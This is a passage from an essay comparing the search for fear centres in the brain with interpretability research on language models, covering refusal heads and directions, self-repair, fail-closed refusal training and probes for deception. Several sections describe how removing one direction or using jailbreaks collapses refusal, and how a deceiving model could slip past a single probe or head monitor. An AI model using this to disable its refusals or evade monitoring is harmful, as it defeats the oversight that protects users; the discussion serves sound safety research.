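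Three women with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain panicked when they inhaled carbon dioxide. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to rip off their masks. They described the sensations as panic and said they were completely new to them. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had found that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear, and he had expected the same in humans. Live Science's *Women with No Fear Feel Panic in Experiments* names the brainstem and the insula as places where the gas might have acted instead.

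This shows that a human brain can produce intense fear, at least in some form, without an amygdala. But the alternative route has a different trigger, and it didn't make S.M. afraid of a tarantula in a pet store. Apparently, nothing substitutes for the amygdala in reacting to that kind of threat. A locationist could also argue that panic at suffocating and fear of snakes are two different emotions.

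The other two patients, A.M. and B.G., are identical twins with nearly the same damage from the same inherited disease. Researchers have tested them repeatedly, and their abilities differ in surprising ways:

| Test | A.M. | B.G. |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to signals of fear | Appropriate | Not appropriate |
| Recognizing fear in voices | Normal | Normal |
| Finding angry faces quickly in a crowd | Impaired | Impaired |
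| Breathing carbon dioxide | Panic | Panic |
| Injection of an adrenaline-like drug | Anxiety, no panic | Panic |

The first row comes from research that began with Becker, Mihov and colleagues (2012), *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala*. *Amygdala lesion profoundly alters altruistic punishment*, a later paper on the twins, adds that only the twin who responded appropriately had a social network of normal size. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2013), in *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, found that the twins were unusually good at telling fearful voices from neutral ones. Healthy people find angry faces in a crowd faster than happy ones, but Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, found the reverse in both twins. So the brain can apparently do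 without the amygdala for some tasks involving threats but not for others.

The drug in the last row makes the heart race and breathing feel difficult, and acts mainly outside the brain. *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) found that the drug raised both twins' heart rates about as much as other people's. B.G. rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10, but A.M. rated hers 0, although every healthy volunteer felt some breathlessness at that dose. A.M. may not have panicked because she didn't feel short of breath.

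The twins' different reactions are weak evidence that each has found a different way around the same damage. Four of the 15 healthy volunteers also panicked on the drug, so a difference between two people isn't surprising. The twins had the disease from birth, and their brains had decades to reorganize, so a route they use now might not exist in other people. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* also notes that small parts of B.G.'s amygdalae survive. To show that A.M. has an alternative route for responding to fear, researchers would have to find a region that she uses for this and B.G. doesn't, and show that she needs that region to respond.

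### Two heads, either of which is enough

Researchers can remove part of a neural network and test the model before it can relearn. But if they remove parts one at a time, they can still miss other ways the model produces the same behavior. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever attention head A or attention head B is working. The table compares this model with one that needs both heads, where 1 means the model refuses and 0 means it doesn't.

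| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both working | 1 | 1 |
| Only A working | 1 | 0 |
| Only B working | 1 | 0 |
| Neither working | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing one head | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ |

In the first model, removing both heads, A and B, eliminates refusal, but removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there. A researcher who removed each head in turn would score both at zero and wrongly conclude that refusal happens somewhere else.

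The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players, avoids this mistake. It imagines switching the heads on one after another, and averages how much each head adds over every possible order. If v is the behavior with the listed heads working, then

Shapley(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)] = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

If two parts of a network, A and B, can each produce a behavior alone, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. It averages how much a part adds over every order in which the parts can be added. A adds the whole behavior when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is half. B also scores half, so the two values add up to the whole behavior.

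However, the Shapley value is also ½ for each head in the model that needs both, although that model is much more fragile. A researcher also needs the results of single removals to tell the two models apart. The exact calculation is impractical for a model like Llama-2-7b-chat, whose 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and more combinations in total than anyone could ever test. Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but many steps in each order leave hundreds of heads switched off, and a model in that state may produce only nonsense.

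These numbers don't distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. If A and B are redundant copies, a request worded to get past one will also get past the other. If A responds to violent words and B to the purpose of the request, the same wording may get past only one. To tell which is the case, researchers have to test each head alone on many kinds of request.

### Backups in language models

Real models have something like this second head. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind disabled attention layers in a language model and found that a later layer often made up for part of the lost effect, which they named the Hydra effect. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar self-repair after disabling single heads in several families of models, though the repair was incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Up to about 30% of the lost effect came back without a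 backup, through a rescaling step just before the output that enlarges the remaining contributions when one disappears.

Self-repair happens while the model processes a prompt, without retraining, so the model must already have the ability to compensate. Self-repair may be one reason Zhou and colleagues could nearly silence the heads they had identified as important for safety with little effect on refusals.

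Degeneracy would also explain why different methods find different neurons. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) studied the rows of a model's weight matrices, each of which produces a single number. They searched for rows that promote compliance with harmful requests, then silenced them to see whether the model would refuse more. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the rows found by either of two search methods raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. The rate for hate had been 49%.

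Yet the two methods chose mostly different rows. The overlap between their top 1% was only 3% to 6% in all four models. This measure is the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so if each list had 100 rows, about six to 11 would be on both. Two random lists would typically share one. The choice of rows clearly mattered, because silencing the rows that one of the methods had chosen produced a refusal rate of 93% for crime, compared with 26% for silencing the same number of random rows in each layer.

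A researcher who used only one method could easily think they had found where refusal is located. In Qwen3-8B, one method's lists for hate and for crime overlapped by about 45%, which suggests a stable location only if we ignore the other method's list. A repeatable ranking doesn't guarantee the right location either. Ranking rows by their average activity gave almost the same order with eight samples of ordinary text as with 128, but using average activity to choose rows for the refusal test reduced refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

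Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are enough to install refusal, but they don't claim that any set is necessary. This doesn't show that the model normally has many ways to refuse, because the edits work by removing rows that favor compliance, and there may be many ways to disrupt compliance. Some of the new refusals were also indiscriminate. On a set of harmless requests that merely look suspicious, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

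Sets of rows that barely overlap could also affect the same direction. In the earlier example, ten heads each wrote a little along a "desperation" direction, and no single head mattered much. Degeneracy among components therefore doesn't rule out a single direction that they all affect.

### One refusal direction or several?

Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones. But in 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that can each affect refusal, and other teams have also found more than one. Eswar and colleagues cite another paper that traces refusal to one neuron that is enough by itself.

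A model with several refusal directions can still stop refusing when it loses just one. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that removing a single direction made refusals collapse in four ordinary models. Six kinds of jailbreak also reduced activity along this direction, by as much as 83%, which suggests that they work partly by suppressing it.

These results are compatible because adding a direction tests whether it can cause refusal, while removing it tests whether refusal can happen without it. A building may have a fire-alarm button on every floor, any of which rings the bell, but if they all use the same wire, cutting it disables them all. Similarly, many directions could each cause refusal through one shared mechanism, so the number of directions is little evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

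Finding several directions doesn't by itself show useful degeneracy, which requires at least one of them to keep working when the others fail.

### The same behavior in different models

Different models can also reach the same behavior in different ways. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) compared refusal in four open models. The main experiment copied activity between pairs of closely matched requests, one acceptable and one not, and measured how much the model's signals for refusal and for moral judgment changed as a result.

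OLMo-3's refusals seem to depend mainly on a cue that something is harmful, while Llama 3.1's seem to depend on moral content more broadly. Copying more of the morality-related activity in OLMo-3 moved the judgment signal by up to 66% of the full effect, but the refusal signal leveled off at about 24%, close to what a single direction for harm could achieve. In Llama 3.1, a similar test moved refusal by 85% and judgment by 79%. The result for Qwen2.5 was unclear, and the evidence for a harm cue in GPT-OSS is only correlational.

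With only 42 pairs of requests, the difference between judgment and refusal in OLMo could be due to chance. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most serious requests in one test, so there wasn't much refusal to explain.

The same edit also affected the models differently. After the refusal direction was removed, accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 75% to 73% in OLMo, but from 75% to 60% in Llama. A developer who had tried the edit only on OLMo would not have expected the drop in Llama.

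Even within OLMo, refusal had no single source. The most important attention head supplied about 12% of the heads' measured contribution, the top ten supplied 45%, and reaching 80% took 67. Feed-forward steps also produced part of the signal.

### Can we tell where the damage is from the errors?

Neurologists often infer the likely site of brain damage from a patient's errors. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that names pictures, in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*. They damaged one of its 40 language layers at a time by adding noise to some of the weights, using 4,840 combinations of layer, amount of damage and strength of noise. They recorded the model's errors on 175 drawings and trained a second network to infer the damage from them.

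The second network identified the exact layer 14.8% of the time (2.5% by chance) and came within five layers 77.6% of the time (27.5% by chance). When the team applied the predicted damage to a fresh copy of the model, the errors closely matched the originals in 81.4% of cases. Predictions with the wrong layer reproduced the errors about as successfully as those with the right one.

Location still mattered somewhat. In a further test, choosing a random layer lowered the share of close matches from 80% to 63%, while keeping the predicted layer but using an average severity lowered it to 42%. The errors are therefore a better guide to how badly the model is damaged than to where the damage is.

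Yang and colleagues think this fits with redundancy between layers, though they accept that their method may be part of the reason. I think their results could equally well come from the opposite arrangement, in which the model needs every layer. In the two-head table, a model that needs both heads fails in the same way whichever one we remove. Similar failures after different kinds of damage show that we can't infer the location of the damage from the failure, but they don't show that one layer can replace another.

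### What an all-clear is worth

Degeneracy matters most to a developer who wants to certify that a model is honest. The hypothetical probe described earlier fires on 90% of deceptive outputs and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of all outputs are deceptive, an output on which the probe doesn't fire has about a 0.1% chance of being deceptive.

Now suppose the model has two routes to deception and uses each half the time. The probe works as before on the first route, but on the second it fires no more often than on honest outputs. The probability of deception after an all-clear is then about 0.6%. If only one deception in ten uses the first route, the probability is 0.9%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the all-clear.

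The proportion of deceptions that take each route may also change. If a developer uses the probe to find deceptive outputs and trains the model not to produce them, deceptions on the first route will become rarer, but those on the second may not. The probe would then fire less often, and the developer could mistake this for a more honest model. The probe's detection rate would also be out of date, because it was measured on the earlier mix of deceptions.

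A second probe helps only if it covers a route that the first one misses. Two probes in different layers may still read the same direction. Disagreement between probes on known deceptions is useful because it shows that at least one probe is missing some of them.

A single probe is less likely to miss a behavior if all the routes that produce it converge before the model acts. Refusals in ordinary models seem to depend on one direction in their activations in this way, which makes them easy to disable but should also make them easy to monitor. If deception had a similar bottleneck, one probe there could be enough to detect it. But showing that known kinds of deception share a bottleneck wouldn't establish that other kinds do.

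### Building in more routes on purpose

Developers may want as much degeneracy as possible in refusal. Coalson and Hong describe ordinary models as fail-open, because the failure of one mechanism leads to harmful compliance. They propose making models fail-closed, so that other mechanisms continue to refuse when one fails. In each of ten training rounds, they find a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, block it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse anyway.

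The most detailed test was in Llama 3 8B, where removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded only from 0% to 1%. A comparison model had been trained with just the newest direction blocked in each round, so it could still use the older ones. Removing its ten directions raised the share from 0% to 97%. Several of its directions could cause refusal when added, but they didn't act as backups for one another.

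The new directions seem to be more than copies, because jailbreaks affected them differently. Two kinds of attack weakened the first two directions by more than half but the next three by only 25% to 45%. Another weakened all five by 10% to 15%. None of the attacks suppressed all the directions at once.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the new method cut the average success rate of attacks from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defense reached 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it refused more harmless requests. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B with the new method.

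This protection makes refusal much harder to locate. The last five of Llama's ten directions showed almost no activity on harmful prompts, and the model kept refusing without any of the ten. Coalson and Hong suspect that some of the later mechanisms are nonlinear, in which case a search for directions wouldn't find them. Someone who checked only the known directions could therefore find them all inactive in a model that still refuses 99% of harmful requests.

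## Does being able to intervene settle the question?

Most of the evidence against emotion centers came from brain scans, which show what is active while someone is afraid but not whether the fear depends on it. This is the best reason to think that the brain's lesson doesn't carry over to neural networks. A researcher can record every number in a network, copy the network, rerun it on the same input and change one number at a time. This solves several problems:

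- Removing an attention head shows whether a behavior depends on it, which a scan can't do.
- A researcher can read and change a single neuron, which is far finer than a voxel.
- An untouched copy of the model is a perfect control. No patient with brain damage has an identical copy without it.
- A researcher can test the altered model before it has any chance to relearn, and repeat the test on thousands of prompts.

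Neuroscientists have long had causal evidence as well as scans. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, point out that brain damage has provided such evidence about language for more than a century. Emotion researchers also had electrical stimulation and patients with brain damage, such as S.M. But strokes and electrical pulses often affect more than one region, so experiments on artificial neural networks are far more precise.

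This precision does not settle the matter. Researchers have tested in several ways whether a change in behavior shows that the concept was in the part they changed, and often it does not.

### Editing facts in the wrong layer

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". As Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the method runs the model three times:

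1. The model reads the normal prompt, and the researcher records its activity. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but, at one token and a few neighboring layers, pastes in the activity from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activity carries information about the fact.

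The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (P restored − P noisy) / (P normal − P noisy)

If the pasted activity raised the probability to 0.462, for example, the effect would be 0.5.

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in feed-forward layers in the early and middle parts of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. They built an editing method, ROME, that replaces a fact by slightly changing the weights of one such layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

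Hase and colleagues tested this on individual facts. If a model stores different facts in different layers, editing a fact should work best in the layer where tracing finds it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. They edited each fact in nine layers, one at a time, to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

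Tracing was almost useless for predicting which edits would work. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was near zero in most layers, and −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect could be part of the reason tracing explained so little. The average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every layer but the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the team also used four editing methods to try erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even on the task most like tracing, always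 editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information gradually over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but choosing where to intervene is a separate question. They warn that their results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

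The arithmetic is the same as in reverse inference. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in a layer that doesn't. Success then has a Bayes factor of 1.03, so it is almost no evidence of whether the edited layer stores the fact.

### Sixteen random heads

The same problem can arise with attention heads and truthfulness, a concept closer to safety. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, began with an earlier study that had made a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 heads. That study trained a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, and chose the heads whose probes were most accurate. It then edited each chosen head by adding the average difference between its activity on true and false answers.

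Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with random ones in Alpaca-7B, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They scored the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. Intervening on the chosen heads worked clearly better than intervening on 16 random sets of the same size, most of which had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would accept this as good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

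But the comparison was biased against the random heads. The method uses the same activity to choose a head and to design its edit, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads by training a small adjustment, acting only through those heads, to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely.

With the best edits, editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as adjusting the attention output of every layer, and so did editing many of the random sets of heads. The team then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full adjustment by themselves, and none of those five had an accurate probe. If that sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, although 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

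The probe-chosen heads kept a slight advantage on a multiple-choice test, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. These heads may have some special connection to the model's ability to identify true answers. But Wang and Veitch don't consider the advantage rigorous evidence of this, and it wouldn't help someone who wanted to control what the model writes.

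They conclude that successful edits can't by themselves provide evidence for localization, except in the trivial sense that an edit there can change the behavior. This is right for a single success, but if equally careful searches found an edit that worked at one head and none that worked at the others, the comparison would be evidence. Their result also applies less directly to the safety heads in Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues disabled those heads without training anything, and disabling most other heads made almost no difference. A trained edit can make a head do something it never did before, so it shows what the head could do. Disabling a head comes closer to showing what it already does, though this method has its own problems.

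### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that an intervention can produce exactly the expected behavior through a part of the model that normally plays no role. The paper studies patching, a method that includes causal tracing, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies activity from one run into the other. The problem arises when the researcher copies only the activity along a single direction.

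Their simplest example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, while unit 2 is always zero. The output is

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 changes with the input but connects to nothing. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it never changes. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network with an input of 1 and copies in activity from a run with an input of 5.

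| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 copied | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, direction through units 1 and 2 copied | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the direction weights units 1 and 2 equally. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so copying the direction's value from the second run into the first adds 2 to each unit. Unit 1 supplies the difference between the inputs, and unit 2 passes it on to the output. The researcher sees the output change to 5 and may conclude that these two units carry the number, although the intact network never uses them for this.

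The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The prompt is a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands over some milk. It breaks off before the recipient's name, and the model correctly supplies "Mary". Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name and that later heads use this signal, while the feed-forward step in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched that step for the direction that would best reverse the signal, and did the same in the residual stream just after it. The percentages in the middle column measure how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores disappeared. Above 100%, the wrong name scored higher on average.

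| What the researchers copied | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in the feed-forward step | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward step | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
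| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward step has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity can't affect anything later. Most of the direction's effect depended on those dimensions. In the residual stream, removing the "disconnected" part, which the three main later heads don't read, made little difference.

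This may also explain what Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues show that in many layers of a larger GPT-2 model, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one such direction. They expect to find these directions in almost any feed-forward step between a part that writes a signal and a part that reads it. A researcher could then rewrite a fact at that step even if the step did not help store it.

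Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They apply the same test to unit 3 in the three-unit network, which does carry the number. After they remove the disconnected part of its direction, copying what remains raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. They also regard a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, since their own experiments often reach much higher rates, such as 85%.

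Their objection shows that failing this test doesn't prove a direction irrelevant. But Makelov and colleagues have stronger evidence. Copying the whole feed-forward step didn't weaken the preference for the right name, and they found effective directions even after replacing the step's weights with random numbers, which seem unlikely to store the position of a name. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything from earlier layers must pass through at that token. Refusal directions and emotion vectors are usually found there, so this problem is less likely to affect them.

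### Why a silenced bird can sing again

Disabling a part avoids the problem of giving it a new function, but it can disturb other parts. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this in zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song. The researchers studied Nif, a small brain area that sends signals to HVC, which controls the song's timing.

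When researchers injected five adult birds with a drug that silences the brain area Nif, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. When the researchers destroyed Nif in five other birds, the songs sounded normal as soon as the birds resumed singing two days later. The two experiments suggest opposite answers to whether the song depends on Nif.

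Recordings from HVC explain the difference. The researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. HVC's activity immediately dropped, and some of the first songs were badly distorted. Over the next few days, both the song and HVC's normal activity returned as HVC adjusted to losing Nif's input. Similarly, silencing the motor cortex in rats ruined a learned sequence of lever presses that survived permanent damage to the same area.

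Otchy and colleagues call a brain area's role in a behavior "permissive" if the behavior needs the area's activity but gets no essential information from it. The role is "instructive" if the area provides information or a computation that the behavior needs. Suddenly silencing an area can't show which role it has.

An animal can recover even when the damaged part was important. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas in monkeys that can each direct the eyes. Permanent damage to either causes only a temporary problem because the other remains. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that muting many inhibitory neurons in HVC itself disrupted birds' songs for 30 to 90 days before they recovered. The form of the disturbance matters too. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond light pulses aimed at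 Nif's connections in HVC didn't disrupt the song. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, says more generally that any one manipulation may give only partial information.

Ablating an attention head in a language model resembles suddenly silencing Nif. Later layers were trained with the head's normal output and are not retrained after the ablation. This may explain some of the damage from blurring Llama-2's safety heads.

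### The Donkey Kong transistor

The other advantage of networks is that researchers can observe and change everything in them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much such access helps by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. In a simulation of the chip, they disabled each of its 3,510 main transistors, one at a time, and checked whether it could still display the first image of each of three Atari games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall).

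Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of a further 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest, about 45%, had no effect. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because as far as these tests could show, they were both necessary for Donkey Kong and specific to it.

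But no transistor has the specific function of running Donkey Kong. Transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and one game may need a circuit to start that the other two don't. Testing a fourth game would probably change the list of transistors that seem specific to one game. A "refusal head" could likewise have a more general function. If it tracks who will be affected by a request, for instance, refusal may depend on it while performance on reading and science tests does not.

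The chip differs from a brain or a language model in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. It has few backups, so a single fault can stop the whole chip. It is still a strong counterexample to the idea that complete access guarantees understanding. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case.

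Jonas and Kording suggest two improvements. Researchers could control exactly which operation the chip performs while they disable a transistor, and they could start from a theory. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one.

### From whether a part matters to what it does

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a similar proposal for neural networks. They distinguish a part's causal relevance (changing it changes the behavior) from its causal role (the operation it performs). Ablation and steering can establish relevance. To find the role, they propose that researchers state what they think the part does, then predict which later activity will change when they alter it and which will stay the same.

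One example comes from mice preparing to make a movement. Neurons on both sides of the brain keep track of the planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, that side soon tracked the plan again. When they silenced both, neither recovered the plan before the delay ended. Together, the results showed that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither intervention could have shown alone.

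The paper is conceptual, but its advice is specific enough to apply to one of Llama-2's safety heads. Refusal falls when a researcher disables the head, and there are at least three possible explanations. The head may detect that a request is harmful, it may trigger a refusal after other parts of the model have detected the harm, or it may have a permissive role like Nif's.

To tell these apart, the researcher could write pairs of requests that differ as little as possible, such as how to pick the lock on one's own door and on a neighbor's. They would copy the head's output from one request to the other and see whether the model refuses. They would also make the same swap in separate prompts that ask the model whether the request is dangerous.

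| Change to the head | If it detects harm | If it only triggers refusal | If its role is permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable it on harmful requests | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Give it the output from the harmless request | Fewer refusals, and the model less often calls the request dangerous | Fewer refusals, but the model still calls the request dangerous | Little change |
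| Give it the output from the harmful request | More refusals, and the model more often calls the request dangerous | More refusals, but the model still calls the request safe | Little change |

The first row shows why ablation can't decide between the explanations. Swapping outputs can decide between them because it gives later layers an input that the head really produces. The researcher should also swap outputs between harmful requests on different subjects. If this changes the refusals, the head may be responding to locks or weapons rather than to harm.

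The researcher has to fix the predictions before the experiment and should try the same swaps on other heads in the same layer. Self-repair could hide an effect, so the researcher would also need to record whether later heads change their output to compensate. It would also help to adapt the songbird experiment by removing the head, then briefly retraining the model on ordinary text that contains no harmful requests or refusals. If refusal came back without practice, as the birds' songs did, the head's role was probably permissive.

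If a head behaved as the second column predicts, that would be good evidence that it helps detect harm, at least for requests like these. It wouldn't be enough to show that monitoring only that head is safe. Wang and Veitch argue that monitoring a model through a few heads requires those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. To check this, the researcher would look for the best edit anywhere else in the model that makes it comply with harmful requests. If such an edit leaves the head's output unchanged, a monitor that reads only that head won't detect that the model has become dangerous.

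## Is the concept one thing or several under one name?

Searching for the part of the brain that produces fear assumes that fear is one thing, just as searching for a model's refusal head assumes that refusal is. Constructionists think this assumption is a large part of why the search for emotion centers failed. People use the word "fear" for a snake on the path, a speech they have to give and a lump that might be cancer. The snake calls for jumping back, the speech for standing still and talking, and the lump for waiting. If the brain prepares the body for what it is about to do, these episodes may have little in common besides the word "fear".

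Having several things under one name differs from degeneracy, in which several mechanisms produce the same result. Here the results differ too, but the shared name makes the difference easy to miss. The two problems are hard to tell apart in practice, because pooling data from many frightened people gives a weak average either way.

Defenders of basic emotions accept that episodes of fear vary, but they consider the differences minor and think the episodes share a common core. A smudged or faint fingerprint can still identify its owner. So the dispute is about how large the variation is and what explains it.

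### Heartbeat, sweat and breath

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) looked for such fingerprints in the body by pooling 202 laboratory studies with a total of 8,443 people. The studies induced an emotion and measured responses such as heart rate. The table gives the average change from resting level in standard deviations.

| | Heart rate | Sweating | Breathing rate |
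|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Neutral material | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

Sweating increased by about half a standard deviation in every emotion, so it is almost useless for telling which emotion a person is having. Heart rate is more informative because it barely changed in disgust, but no response was specific to one emotion.

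The results behind the averages also vary widely. About 83% of the variation among the 37 heart-rate results for fear was beyond what sampling error would explain. A classifier that used all the measures together named the right category 31.5% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six categories. The measures therefore distinguish the categories weakly at best, but the test was rough. More than half of the values were missing and the team had to estimate them, which could have blurred a real pattern.

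Differences in method explained very little of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues tested three groups of features, covering the volunteers, the experiment and the quality of the recordings, and no group of features accounted for more than 5% of the variance in any emotion. They couldn't test the constructionist explanation directly, because few studies had reported the details of the situation. Their result therefore shows that episodes of fear differ a lot, but not that the situation causes the differences.

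### Heights, spiders and other people

McVeigh, Kleckner and colleagues (2024), in *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, varied the situation on purpose. Their volunteers watched 36 short videos about heights, spiders or social encounters, and rated their fear after each. Every set included mild and frightening clips. One height video showed a walk down some stairs, for example, and another a walk along the edge of a cliff. About 95 people provided usable recordings of sweating or heartbeat. The team then compared several versions of the equation

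fear = β × bodily response + b

In one version, β and b were the same for everybody in every situation, as they should be if fear has a single bodily profile. In other versions, they could differ between people, between situations or both. Suppose a person's heart speeds up as heights get scarier but slows down as spiders get scarier. Averaged over both situations, β could be zero, and a researcher would conclude that the heart has nothing to do with fear.

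The versions that allowed for the situation performed much better. People also differed, but in ways that depended on the situation. Some of the advantage could have come from b rather than β. If the spider clips were scarier on average, knowing the situation would help predict fear even if the body responded the same way every time.

Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024), in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, ran a similar experiment in a brain scanner. The great majority of the regions that predicted fear did so only in some situations. According to Northeastern University's *Afraid of spiders?*, the amygdala predicted fear of heights but not fear in some of the other situations. With only 21 volunteers, though, the study could easily have missed a weaker link in those situations.

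Splitting fear into several states can also help locationists. *Human threat circuits* reports brain scans of 40 women who learned to expect a painful shock, a clip of an attacking bear or a clip of an attacking man. The three threats produced different activity in the amygdala and the hypothalamus, as earlier research on rodents had suggested. If fear consists of three or four states, each might still have its own location. S.M.'s case is consistent with this, since she panicked when she inhaled carbon dioxide but laughed at the monsters in the haunted house. But "where is fear?" would then no longer have one answer, and if every new situation needed its own kind of fear, the list of fears would become a list of situations.

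### More than good or bad

In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025) present evidence against a stronger claim that constructionists could make, that the body registers only core affect (how pleasant and how arousing an experience is) and people supply the rest with words. They filmed the faces of 110 students with an ordinary camera, a near-infrared camera and a thermal camera, which together pick up blood flow and temperature as well as expressions. The students watched clips chosen to produce disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion, and rated each clip for pleasantness and arousal.

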